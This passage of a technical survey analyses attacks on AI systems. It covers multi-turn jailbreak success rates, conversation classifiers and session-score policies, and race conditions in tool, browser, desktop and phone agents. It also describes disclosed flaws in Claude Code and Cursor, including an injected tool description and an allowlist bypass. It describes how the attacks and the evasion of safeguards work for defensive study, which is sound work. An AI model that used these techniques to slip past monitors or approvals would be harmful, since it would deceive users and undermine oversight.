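This formula comes close to two results from 2025. The 35% single-turn rate in *AutoAdv* would become 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%, over five independent attempts, and the measured rate over five turns was 86%. A rate of 3.8% would become 1 − 0.962²⁰, or about 54%, over 20 attempts, and Crescendo reached 54.2% against the circuit breakers with up to ten turns and ten backtracks.

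The close match is partly luck. The formula overstates what retries achieve, because some requests are harder than others and repeated attempts at a hard one tend to keep failing. Also, not every turn is a real attempt, since the attacker requests nothing forbidden in the opening turns of a Crescendo attack. But the calculation shows that extra attempts could produce gaps of this size, so the gaps alone are not evidence that context weakens a model's defences.

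The scoring rule can hide the problem. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) points out that if a harmful reply in any turn counts as success, an N-turn attack should be compared with a single-turn attack that gets N attempts. It therefore counts only the final turn, so every attack gets one chance. This is fairer to single-turn attacks, but it ignores harmful replies from earlier turns, which a defender would want to count.

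Zhang and colleagues measured how much retries and judges affect the success rates of five multi-turn attack methods. They first ran each method with its original settings, which allowed up to 50 interactions, on 159 requests from HarmBench. Then they limited each method to ten interactions with no restarts. Finally, they counted an attack as successful only if three different judges agreed. The table gives the success rates against GPT-5.

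| Method | Original settings | At most ten interactions | Ten interactions, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Crescendo rises from last place to second, while Foot-In-The-Door drops from second to last, mostly because its own judge was lenient. The comparison includes no single-turn attacks, so it can't settle the dispute, but it makes any single published success rate hard to interpret.

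### Evidence that the turns themselves matter

*Speak Out of Turn* (2024) merged the parts of a divided request into a single turn. The model answered some of the questions, but its replies were much less harmful than when the parts came one by one. If extra attempts were the whole explanation for the success of multi-turn attacks, the same material in one message would work just as well per attempt. The test only approximates that comparison, and its models are now more than two years old, but it is the most direct evidence for an effect of context.

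*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) reports similar average success rates for single-turn prompts (21.0%) and multi-turn ones (24.1%), but the two formats often succeeded with different prompts. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only over several turns, and 8.3% worked only as a single prompt. For GPT-3.5, none worked only over several turns, but a third worked only as a single prompt. These percentages are weak evidence, because those for Claude 3 Opus could come from as few as 12 successful attacks (5 and 1 of 12). Still, a developer who tested only one format would have missed some of the failures.

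Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *MultiBreak* that some categories of request that looked safe in single-turn tests succeeded much more often over several turns. They built their collection of 10,389 multi-turn prompts by generating candidates, trying them on several models and keeping those that worked. The collection is therefore a demanding test for a defence but a poor basis for comparing single-turn and multi-turn attacks, because its multi-turn prompts were chosen for having already succeeded.

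Extra attempts can't explain all of Cisco's results either. The success rate against Nova Lite fell by 35 points, and more attempts at the same requests cannot lower the rate, so the single prompts and the conversations must have differed in more than length. Conley and Chang call their analysis "comparative rather than causal".

A fair comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks would give both attackers the same forbidden requests, the same model and settings, and the same total number of messages, including retries and restarts. It would use one judge, one rule about which turns count, and one method of choosing prompts. Both attackers would also need similar skill and the same chance to learn from refusals, so a study couldn't compare experts working by hand with an automated single-turn attack. The studies with the largest gaps each fail at least one of these conditions.

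Defenders face a real risk under either explanation, since nothing stops an attacker from trying again, but the two explanations call for different remedies. If most of the gain comes from repetition, a system can count suspicious attempts and suspend users who persist. If most of it comes from context, the filter has to evaluate the whole conversation.

### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

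Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen conversations with Claude. They are trained on synthetic examples based on a written set of rules, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous generation had one classifier for the user's input and another for Claude's output, and testers found two ways past it. They scattered the parts of a harmful request through a long harmless text and had the model put them together. They also got the model to answer in coded language that made sense only when read with the question. In both cases, the harm was in the combination of input and output, but each classifier examined only one of them.

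Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then checks the reply in small batches as the model writes it, each time with the conversation so far as context. Such a classifier must not penalise a harmless opening just because some conversations that start that way become harmful. For this reason, when Cunningham and colleagues later added a classifier that uses less compute, they changed its training to give the most weight to the parts of a conversation where the harm is apparent.

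Running a language model over every exchange took a lot of compute, so the final system works in two stages. First, a linear probe, which needs very little compute, scores the exchange using numbers that Claude has already computed while writing its reply. If the score is high, a small language model also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. About 5.5% of traffic reached the second stage. The table compares four versions.

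| System | Computing cost relative to the previous generation | Serious flaws per 1,000 test queries | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two language models in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system refused 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000, during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that ended on 1 January 2026. The original paper on Constitutional Classifiers reported a refusal rate of 0.38% and a 23% increase in the cost of running the model. If the previous generation in the table also adds about 23%, the new system adds less than 1%.

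The evidence for better security is weaker than the evidence for lower cost. An attack counted as a serious flaw if it got substantial answers to more than five of eight test questions. Testers found 13 serious flaws in the previous generation, two in the exchange classifier and one in the final system, but they sent far fewer queries to the two newer systems. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found about four in each. The lower counts are encouraging but could be chance. Cunningham and colleagues don't report results for multi-turn attacks separately, so the case that their classifier catches requests divided across turns rests mainly on its design.

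### Policies that keep a running score

Some security products sit between an application and the model and must judge messages within milliseconds, without calling another language model. They can score each message by matching it against suspicious phrases and then combine the scores. Corll shows why averaging the scores works badly. If every message scores 0.5 and the limit is 0.7, the average stays at 0.5 no matter how many such messages the user sends.

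Corll's alternative starts with the highest score of any single message. It adds 0.45 times the share of messages that match a suspicious phrase, 0.15 for each additional category of phrase, and more for rising scores and near-repetition. Four messages that each score 0.5 in the same category now give 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, and the system blocks the conversation. In a test, the formula caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and wrongly blocked 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.20%). Nearly all the attacks were artificially assembled from sentences in a public collection of jailbreak prompts.

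The formula caught nothing in two other collections, where the attacks used innocuous language. If every message in a conversation scores zero, the conversation does too. Corll leaves these collections out of the main result because phrase matching can't detect such attacks. That is fair given what the product is for, but Crescendo is an attack of this kind.

A defense can also count an agent's actions. *Blocking Slow-Burn Attacks* (Sinha and Zaharia, Databricks, July 2026) demonstrates this with Omnigent, an open-source tool for governing agents. In its example, a user asks an agent to do a quarterly supplier review. The agent follows a checklist on a shared wiki, where an attacker has added a step to send a copy of the finished report to an outside address. Without a policy, the agent reads two confidential documents, writes the report and emails it to both the reviewers and the attacker.

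Under the policy, the harness keeps a score for the session. Opening a document adds 30, and the email tool stops working once the score reaches 50. The second document brings the score to 60, so the harness blocks the email. A filter that checked only the email would have found an ordinary business report, but the policy also accounts for what the agent read before writing it. Because the harness applies the policy, planted text can't override it, and the agent has no tool for removing a policy or raising the limit.

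A rule about single actions could have caught this attack, although Sinha and Zaharia say that none could. The email tool exists to send reports to a known list of reviewers, and a rule that permits only those recipients would have refused the outside address without any record of earlier messages. Uchibeke tested such a rule for payments. None of the 69,297 runs with the rule ended in a forbidden payment, compared with 140 of 76,842 without it, and 25,370 of the runs with the rule still included a permitted payment. The rule compared the actual recipient with the list, so claims in the conversation about earlier checks had no effect. Uchibeke works for the company that developed the rule's specification, and the result assumes that the list is correct. A session score is more useful where nobody can list the recipients in advance.

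The score also counts documents without regard to how sensitive they are, so an agent that leaks everything from a single document scores only 30 and can still send its email.

### False alarms in long sessions

In the Databricks example, an agent doing an honest supplier review opens the same two documents, reaches the same score of 60 and loses its email tool too. Sinha and Zaharia acknowledge this and suggest that the policy could ask a person for approval instead of refusing. The reviewer would then have to approve every routine report. In an earlier post on Omnigent, Databricks gives fatigue from approval prompts as a reason not to ask about every action. Sinha and Zaharia describe one demonstration and give no false alarm rate.

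Any score that only rises will eventually block a long session, however innocent. Letting it fall with time would help honest users, but also an attacker who is willing to wait. In a later post, Databricks describes a policy that instead records whether the session has involved private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, and blocks the outgoing step once two of the three have occurred. Databricks says that work involving only one of them is never blocked. A hundred private documents count the same as one, so length alone doesn't trigger a block. The policy would still stop the supplier review from sending data out if the operator classed the shared wiki as untrusted, because the agent also reads private documents.

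Corll's formula treats length differently because it uses the share of suspicious messages rather than their number. One phrase with a weight of 0.5 gives a score of 0.725 in a two-message conversation, which the system blocks, but only 0.545 in a ten-message one, which it allows. This protects long legitimate sessions, but it also lets an attacker lower the score by adding harmless messages. Of the 54 attacks the formula missed, 15 had harmless openings. The harmless conversations it blocked included role-play, fiction and discussions of what AI can do.

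The probability formula for repeated attacks also applies to innocent users. If a classifier wrongly refuses 0.05% of queries at random, a session of 200 queries has a chance of 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 10%, of at least one refusal. At the older rate of 0.38%, the chance would be 53%. Real errors probably cluster around certain subjects, so a chemist might get several refusals in an afternoon while most people never get one.

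Attacks are rare, which makes this worse. They made up 5.5% of the conversations in Corll's test, and about four in five blocked conversations were attacks. If only one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, the same error rates would produce about 13 false alarms for each attack caught. An operator could accept that if each alarm only sent the conversation to a slower, more accurate check, as alarms from the probe in Anthropic's system do, but could hardly accept it if each alarm ended the session.

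## Agents that act on a file or web page that has since changed

A divided request can succeed because the conversation around each message changes. The files, calendars and web pages an agent relies on can also change, because other people and programs can edit them while the model works out what to do. This is the same problem as the file race, but with much more time between the check and the use. The TOCTOU-Bench experiment examines it in detail for agents that call tools such as email and calendars, and the DynWeb experiment does so for agents that operate a web browser.

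### Races between two tool calls

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a free hour in a shared calendar and book a meeting. The agent reads the calendar with one tool call and creates the event with another. A colleague may take the hour while the model processes the first result and writes the second call. Lilienthal and Hong built TOCTOU-Bench to study tasks with this structure.

They started with AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office accounts. Each AgentDojo task pairs a request with a reference sequence of tool calls that fulfils it. They removed two kinds of task from the original 97: those about prompt injection, and those that needed only one call, because a race requires a check and a separate use. They labelled the remaining 66 by hand. A task counted as potentially vulnerable if an early call read some state, a later call depended on that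 state being unchanged, and the state could change in between. They found 56 such tasks (85%).

The labels mark possible races, and the evaluation includes no attacker who alters an inbox or a calendar between the agent's read and its action. The labels cover what Bishop and Dilger call the programming condition but not the environmental condition, which is whether anyone untrusted could make the change. A calendar that only its owner can edit counts the same as a channel where strangers post. The 85% figure therefore shows that agents do most of their work by reading something and then acting on it, but not how much of that work an attacker could exploit.

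### Rewriting, monitoring and fusing

Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences with GPT-4o as the agent's model. One works on the user's request, one on the agent's plan and one on the tool call.

Prompt rewriting changes the request before the agent receives it. For example, a request to check whether a file exists and then open it becomes a request to open the file only if it exists at that moment. GPT-4o produced vulnerable plans for 55 of the 66 original requests and 53 of the rewritten ones, and no safe plan became vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong suggest that the requests were too explicit to leave the planner much choice. Rewriting also cannot combine a read and a write into a single step if the agent has a separate tool for each.

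State integrity monitoring looks for risky pairs of tools. Before the agent runs, GPT-4o reads the tool descriptions and labels every ordered pair by whether the first tool could read something that the second then changes. The monitor stores the risky pairs in a finite state automaton, a simple machine that changes state with each tool call. If a proposed call would complete a risky pair, the monitor halts it and alerts the user.

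The monitor detected 25% of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's reference sequences and 14% in the sequences that the agent planned itself. That corresponds to 14 and 8 of the 56 tasks. The abstract calls the 25% "detection accuracy", but it is a true positive rate (TPR), which says nothing about false alarms. The other reported measure, the area under the curve (AUC), fills that in. Guessing scores 0.5 on it and a perfect detector scores 1. For a detector that only answers yes or no,

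AUC = (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

where FPR is the false positive rate. The reported values are 0.62 and 0.57. With no false alarms at all, the formula gives 0.625 and 0.57, whereas a single false alarm among the ten harmless tasks would lower each by 0.05. So the monitor apparently raised no false alarms, but it missed most of the races. Lilienthal and Hong blame its limited input: it had only the tool descriptions, while the people who labelled the tasks also considered the request and the plan.

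When the monitor finds a risky pair of calls, the harness applies tool fusing, which replaces the second call with a combined tool that performs both operations without running the model in between. In the Slack environment, this cut the average time between the two operations from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. The gap shrank because the model took about a second to produce each step in the published logs, while an ordinary tool call took less than a tenth of a second.

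Fusing two tool calls doesn't always protect the decision made between them. In one logged task, the agent has to find the Slack channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug and reply there. It lists the channels, reads the messages in four of them, chooses one and writes a reply. The monitor then fuses listing the channels with sending the reply, so the combined tool fetches a fresh list immediately before it sends. But the model has already chosen the channel and written the text, and if Alice has deleted her question in the meantime, a fresh list of channels won't show that. To protect the decision, the combined tool would have to check what the decision depended on, for example by sending the reply only if the question is still there.

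### How 55 vulnerable plans fit with a rate of 12%

When Lilienthal and Hong combined all three defences, the share of executed trajectories (the sequences of calls the agent actually made) with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% figure is puzzling, because 55 of the 66 plans, or 83%, were vulnerable.

The 12% may count only the trajectories that the monitor flagged. The monitor caught about eight vulnerable tasks in the agent's own sequences, and 8/66 is 12%. Five flagged tasks would give the 8% after the defences. The paper does not confirm this reading. A less likely explanation is that agents often stopped or changed course before the second call. Most of the 55 plans would then have to differ from what the agent did, and the paper does not report such a difference.

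If this explanation is right, the monitor flagged eight trajectories without prompt rewriting and five with it. The 92% it did not flag were not necessarily safe, since it missed about six races in seven. Under either explanation, the improvement is about three tasks with one model, which could easily be chance. The drop in time between calls, from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds in the combined test, is a firmer result, but it shortens each window without making it any safer to rely on an old reading.

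The model's context can also hold an outdated copy of a file. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) tests this with 40 question-answering tasks. The test program alters a fact in a file, such as a name or a date, before the agent starts, then restores the original as soon as the agent has read the altered passage. The file is now correct, but the agent may still answer from the wrong text in its context. Someone who opens the file to investigate a bad answer will find nothing wrong. Rereading the file would give the agent the right fact, but the agent has no indication that it needs to.

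### Ten browser agents on changing pages

DynWeb, the benchmark by Jiang and colleagues, tests the gap between when a browser agent captures a page and when it acts on it, within a single step. The assumed attacker runs a website the agent visits and can change the site's content at any time, but cannot tamper with the agent, its model or its instructions. The page must also keep working normally for human visitors.

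Jiang and colleagues built nine test pages that change on a fixed schedule and added five cases on real websites. They ran ten open-source agents on all 14 cases. The table groups the cases by what changes.

| What changes | Built cases | Real cases | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Subscription pop-up, rotating advertisement, late-loading advertisement | Rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon | 7 of 10 |
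| Data | Ticket price, share price, stock level, auction bid | Prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, a shared Google Sheet | 10 of 10 |
| Expiring state | One-time password, timed CAPTCHA | None | 10 of 10 |

Seven of the ten agents failed all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, failed every case except the five with layout changes. In total, the agents failed in 125 of the 140 combinations of agent and case.

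For the three exceptions, the harness tells the browser to click a particular page element, such as a link or button, identified by its place in the page's structure. If a pop-up covers the element, the instruction still refers to that element. If the element disappears, the click usually fails instead of landing on something else. The other agents click at screen coordinates, so the click goes to whatever is there when it arrives. Midscene reads the page's structure but clicks at coordinates, and it failed every layout case, which shows that how an agent clicks matters more than how it reads the page.

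Binding to an element does not help with the other two types because the element stays the same. When a price changes, the agent still clicks the purchase button it meant to click. When a one-time password expires, the agent types it into the right box and the website rejects it. If the agent is always slower than the time limit, it can retry forever without succeeding.

These failures are not equally serious. On Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, the agent only had to report a price, and it failed if the price had moved by the time it answered. A person would often fail at this too when prices move fast, and the study has no human comparison. The built pages also time each change so that it can catch a slow agent. DynWeb therefore shows what agents do when a page changes at a bad moment, but not how often that happens in ordinary browsing. Jiang and colleagues give one natural example from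 the Forbes homepage, where a late advertisement covered the spot that a reader would click.

### A ticket that becomes too expensive

In the ticket case, the user tells the agent to buy a plane ticket if it costs $600 or less. The agent captures the page while the price is $500, so the model decides to buy. During planning, the price rises to $700, and then the harness clicks the purchase button. The next page does not display the new price, so the agent has no second chance to notice the increase. The user pays $200 more than the agent expected and $100 more than the limit.

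The agent read the page, compared the price with the user's $600 limit and clicked the button, all correctly. However, it used the price from when it read the page, and the limit applied to the price when it clicked.

Suppose the price had risen to $550 instead. The agent's figure would be out of date, but the purchase would still satisfy the user's request. A defence that stops after any change would block the purchase, while one that checks the new price against the limit would allow it.

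### Validation before execution

Jiang and colleagues propose a defence of the first sort, which they call pre-execution validation. It works as follows:

1. When the agent captures the page, the harness attaches two monitors that are standard features of web browsers. One records changes to the page's text, structure and important attributes, such as a link's destination or whether a button is disabled. The other records changes in the size of visible elements.
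2. The monitors keep a log while the model plans.
3. Immediately before the action, the harness inspects the log.
4. If the log is empty, the harness carries out the action. If it contains any change, the harness cancels the action and alerts the user.

In the ticket case, the new price is a change of text, so the harness cancels the purchase.

Jiang and colleagues added the defence to one of the ten agents, OpenAI's sample app for computer use, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. A case counted as a failure if the agent went wrong in any of the ten runs. The unprotected agent failed all 14 cases. It also failed all 14 when its system prompt included an instruction to be careful about page updates, which agrees with the small effect of prompt rewriting in TOCTOU-Bench. With validation, it failed none. The defence added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, compared with the 5 to 15 seconds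 that the model typically takes. The defence is a research prototype, and they mention no fix by the developers of the ten agents.

The perfect score measures only whether the agent did the wrong thing, so a harness that cancelled every action would also get it. Jiang and colleagues report neither how many tasks the protected agent completed nor how often it stopped unnecessarily, though they acknowledge that advertisements and other moving parts can cause this. The problem could be severe on some of their own test sites. Yahoo Finance updates its share prices every few seconds during trading hours, so the log would rarely be empty after a planning step of 5 to 15 seconds. When a password expires, cancelling the action avoids a useless attempt but does not log the user in.

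### Why a shorter window is not an atomic operation

An operation is atomic if nothing else can take effect between its parts. Validation before execution is not atomic, because the harness inspects the log and then sends the click as a separate command. Jiang and colleagues measured the remaining window at about 0.13 seconds. That is about 77 times shorter than ten seconds of planning, but the page can still change within it.

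How much protection this gives depends on whether an attacker can predict when the window will open. Suppose that the planning time is equally likely to be anything between a and b seconds, and that the remaining window lasts w seconds. If w is smaller than b − a, an attacker who changes the page at the best possible moment succeeds with probability

w / (b − a)

Jiang and colleagues estimated that planning takes 10 to 15 seconds, which gives a predicted attack success rate of 0.13/5, or 2.6%. In a stress test, they changed the page either 13 seconds after the agent's observation or at a random moment between 10 and 15 seconds after it. The attack succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials with the fixed time and 3 of 1,000 with the random one. The formula predicts about 26 successes in each case, so real planning times evidently do not follow the simple model.

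These rates are low, but if 10,000 agents visited a malicious page, 0.2% would still mean 20 successful attacks. The formula depends on how much the planning time varies, not its length. If an attacker could predict the planning time to within 0.13 seconds, the probability would rise to 1.

Databases offer atomic operations, which can be compared with a late check. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using 16 infrastructure tasks, such as restarting a failed job or deleting an unused file. Another process changed the database record after the agent had read it. In one set of tests, the researchers forced the change to happen between the check and the write. In the other, several processes made changes at random times. The table compares four ways of writing to the database.

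| Method | Unsafe writes, change forced into the gap | Unsafe writes, random timing | Harmless changes blocked (forced timing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 66.0% in one heavy-load setting | 0% |
| Separate check just before the write | 45.5% | At most 0.2% | 0% |
| Write only if the record's version is unchanged | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Write only if the safety conditions still hold | 0% | 0% | 0% |

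The separate check seems almost perfect when changes arrive at random, but it is worthless when somebody controls the timing. The 45.5% figure is the worst possible result, because five of the 11 test conditions were dangerous and the dangerous change got through in all five. The last two methods check and write in a single database statement, so the record cannot change between the two steps.

A version number changes whenever anybody edits the record, even if the edit doesn't affect the agent's action. The version check therefore stopped agents after most harmless changes. In the table, under heavy load with 70% of the changes harmless, agents completed 33.5% of their attempts safely with the version check and 77.8% with the check on the conditions themselves. Pre-execution validation in the browser also stops for harmless changes, like the version check, and leaves a gap before the action,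 like the separate check.

Testing the conditions protects only against what the designer thought to include. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that the stated conditions didn't cover, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it, and this method missed all five. The version check caught three. The two it missed involved changes stored elsewhere in the database. In one of these, the agent deleted a file just after another job had started to depend on it.

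The researchers then tried to fix that case by adding a search for dependent jobs to the delete statement. This worked if the dependent job had already saved its entry, but if the job was saving it at the same moment, the statement missed it in all 100 trials. The deletion became safe only when both processes had to obtain the same lock first. So even a single statement is not enough if it checks facts stored in several places that other programs can change independently.

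The harness should store the version number itself. When it relied on the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because models sometimes wrote a different number from the one they had received. One model did so in 43.7% of its requests. The wording of a refusal also affects what the agent does next. When the harness reported only that the version had changed and supplied a possibly outdated copy of the record, models tried the unsafe action again in 48.2% of cases. When it named the failed condition and gave the current value, they did so in 1.6%. These tests used small open models, so larger ones may make both mistakes less often.

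Web browsers have no general equivalent of a conditional write. Jiang and colleagues suggest two features that could provide one. A browser could briefly freeze the part of the page around the target, or it could accept a click with a condition attached and perform it only if the condition still holds. Either feature would deal with pop-ups and moving buttons but wouldn't fully solve the ticket case, because the seller's server sets the price and the page may already show an old one. The seller would have to accept an order with a maximum price, much as a stock exchange accepts a limit order.

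### Desktop and phone agents

Studies from 2026 found the same gap outside the browser. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) timed an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks on an Ubuntu desktop. The delay between screenshot and action averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. Xu then tested what happened when, during the delay, another program displayed a new window or altered a web page without leaving a visible trace.

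The proposed defence takes a second screenshot just before each click and compares it with the first, checking the area around the target separately from the rest of the screen. It also checks the list of open windows. It stopped the click in all 180 trials with a visible change, but in only one of 45 with an invisible change, and that was because of an unrelated animation. Comparing screenshots cannot detect a change that alters no pixels, so catching invisible changes also requires checking the page's structure.

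The defence is less useful against visible changes than its result suggests. In 45 of the 180 trials, the new window was a banner in a corner of the screen. Such banners never diverted a click when the defence was off, so in those trials it stopped an agent that would probably have clicked the right thing. The defence reacts if more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the target area change, which is an area of roughly 64 by 64 pixels on a 1920 by 1080 screen. Xu found no false alarms in 30 ordinary trials, but a true rate of nearly 10% would still be plausible with so few trials, and false alarms would surely be more common on a desktop with a video playing.

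The desktop attacks also assume that the attacker's program is already running in the user's session, where it can often do serious damage without an agent. On a phone, the same assumption gives the attacker much less, because Android isolates apps and makes them ask for permissions. *Mind the Gap: Action Rebinding Attacks against Android GUI Agents* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) showed that an app with no sensitive permissions could benefit from the agent's permissions. Android delivers a tap to whichever app is at that position on the screen, so if a different app comes to the front while the model is planning, that app receives the tap. This can also happen by accident, for example when a tap meant to send a message answers an incoming call.

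All six agents in the study were vulnerable, and redirecting a single tap worked every time. One of them, AppAgent, picks its targets from a structured description of the screen but then taps a location, so it is vulnerable for the same reason as Midscene. A harness could reduce the risk by recording which app it observed and refusing to tap if another app is in front. A short gap would remain between the check and the tap, as with any separate check.

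The average delay between observation and action ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent and the task. It hardly varied for some agents, such as mobiagent, whose three averages were 5.50, 5.58 and 5.58 seconds. This consistency weakens the argument by Jiang and colleagues that planning times are too random for an attacker to predict, although individual runs may vary more than averages do. Qian and colleagues also found that forcing an agent to reason for longer, which some developers do for safety, lengthens the delay and makes the attack more reliable.

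Races are only one reason agents click the wrong thing, and probably not the main one. In *Visual Confused Deputy*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) list races alongside misread screens and tampered screenshots. They cite an earlier benchmark in which 56.7% of agents' actions missed their target, and consider misreading the dominant cause. Their safeguard compares the click target and the model's stated reasoning with examples of permitted and forbidden actions. It addresses misreading and some tampering, but not races.

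In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026), 26.3% of software failures came from information about the screen that was outdated, did not exist or did not belong to the actual target. The study does not report how much of this was due to timing alone. In one example, UI-TARS-desktop, also one of the ten agents in DynWeb, sent a click to the wrong window because its screenshot did not show which window would receive it.

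Agents may also do better if they keep observing while they work. *EnvOS* (2026), which tests computer-use agents with harmless changes between check and use, cites a study of 100 browser tasks on changing pages. Agents in that study scored 17 to 48 percentage points higher when they received more information about what happened between steps, such as key video frames and audio transcripts. The extra information helps an agent notice a change before it chooses its next action, but the page can still change after the choice.

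## Approvals that stay valid after the approved thing changes

Coding agents ask their users whether to trust a project, start a tool or run a command, and the harness often stores the answer to avoid asking again. That answer can go out of date, and the gap between approval and use may last for months. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found several flaws of this kind in Claude Code and in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Five of them have CVE numbers, which identify publicly disclosed flaws, and the vendors have patched all five.

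### Code that runs before the user answers

Donenfeld and Vanunu of the security company Check Point explain in *Caught in the Hook* (2026) how older versions of Claude Code could run a project's code before the user answered the start-up trust dialog. A project can include a Claude Code settings file so that everyone working on it gets the same configuration, and anyone who can contribute to the project can edit that file.

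Donenfeld and Vanunu first looked at hooks, commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. A hook in the project's settings ran as soon as the user accepted the dialog. The dialog mentioned running files "with your permission", and Claude Code normally asks before it runs a shell command, so they had expected it to ask again before running the hook. In this case the user gave approval before anything ran, but the approval covered less than what Claude Code then did. Anthropic replaced the dialog with a clearer warning in August 2025.

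The next flaw, CVE-2025-59536, let the start-up commands of a project's MCP servers run before the user had answered the dialog. MCP servers are programs that supply an agent with tools, and Claude Code has two settings that let a user approve a project's servers automatically. The project's own settings file could contain those settings, so whoever wrote an untrusted project could approve its servers on the user's behalf. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025) gives 1.0.111 as the fixed version. Claude Code now waits for the user's approval before it starts any such server, whatever the project's settings contain.

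CVE-2026-21852 let attackers steal a user's API key during the same interval. A project setting could redirect Claude Code's requests from Anthropic to another address, and Claude Code sent several requests before the user had answered the dialog. Each request included the API key, which gives access to the user's account and its billing. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, version 2.0.65 fixed the flaw. Claude Code now sends no requests until the user has confirmed trust.

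NVD lists GitHub's severity score of 5.3 out of 10 for the key theft, while Rashidi cites 7.5. Donenfeld and Vanunu's tests give a reason to prefer the higher score, because one stolen key was enough to read and delete files in a whole team's shared workspace. The damage could therefore extend well beyond the developer who opened the project.

A similar flaw in Claude Code involved plugins for Yarn, a JavaScript package manager. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes how a project's plugins could run before the user accepted the dialog, and lists version 1.0.39 as the fix. This was the third feature found to act on a project's content too early. Fixing each one separately doesn't rule out a fourth, so it would be safer for the harness to load nothing from a project until the user has answered the dialog.

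### An approval attached to a name

In Cursor, a project can list the MCP servers it uses in a configuration file. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the server on the user's computer, and the command's arguments. Cursor asked for approval the first time it found an entry. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) showed in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor attached this approval to the entry's name. Someone could add a harmless entry to a shared project, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. Cursor ran the new command without asking, and did so again every time the colleague opened the project.

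This meets the formal condition for a TOCTOU vulnerability. The action a is "start the server with this name", Bind(a, s_c) is the harmless command that the colleague approved, and Bind(a, s_u) is its replacement. The approval never expired, so the attacker could make the swap at any time afterward, whereas in the Unix file race they have only milliseconds.

The attack described in MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) requires either permission to change a project branch that the victim uses or the ability to write files on the victim's machine. That rules out most strangers, but not a dishonest colleague or someone who has taken over a colleague's account. An assessment attached to the record in August 2025 lists no exploitation.

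Cursor released a fix in version 1.3 on 29 July 2025, 13 days after the report. Cursor didn't mention the flaw in the release notes, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version. Any change to an entry, even an added space, now brings up a new approval prompt.

### Tool descriptions that change on the server

Checking the configuration file does not cover everything an MCP server supplies. When an agent connects, the server sends a list of its tools, each with a name, a natural-language description and the inputs it accepts. The harness puts these descriptions into the model's context so that the model can decide when to use each tool.

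Suppose a user approves a weather tool described as returning the forecast for a named city. A month later, the server sends a new description under the same name, with an added instruction for the model to supply the user's home address. If the harness stores approvals by tool name, it adds the new description to the model's context without asking the user again. The description is then a prompt injection delivered through a channel the user has approved. Checking the configuration file would not reveal the change, because the file still contains the same server address.

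The June 2025 version of the MCP specification partly addresses this problem. It requires applications to obtain the user's consent before they invoke a tool, and it advises them to distrust descriptions of a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server. It also says that servers that support change notifications should notify clients when their list of tools changes. A dishonest server can leave the notification out, so the harness has to compare the descriptions itself.

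The harness can keep a copy of the tool description that the user approved and ask for approval again if the server sends a different one. This detects changes to the text that the model reads, but a server can also change what the tool does without changing the description. If the server runs on somebody else's computer, the harness has no code to compare.

### The same command in a different environment

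What a command does can depend on environment variables as well as its exact text. These variables are named settings that a shell passes to each program it starts, and they may determine where a program looks for its components or which helper program it opens.

CVE-2026-22708 affected Cursor's Auto-Run mode when the user had set an allowlist of commands that could run without approval. NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail* explains that certain shell built-ins (commands the shell carries out itself) could run without approval even if they were not on the list. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent run these built-ins and change environment variables that influenced commands the user trusted. The trusted command's text was the same at the check and at the use, but its effect was different.

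The researcher who found the flaw, writing as danusminimus, reports in *Cursor Allowlist Bypass (CVE-2026-22708)* that it worked even with an empty allowlist. Some versions of the attack needed no approval, while others prepared the environment and then waited for the user to approve a harmless-looking command.

NVD confirms that version 2.3 fixed the flaw. The fix came in January 2026, about five months after the report. In the meantime, Cursor called the problem systemic. The MCP flaw took 13 days to fix, perhaps because comparing an entry with its approved version is simpler than controlling everything that can influence a command. Cursor's guidance, as danusminimus quotes it, describes the allowlist as "best-effort" and warns that bypasses are possible.

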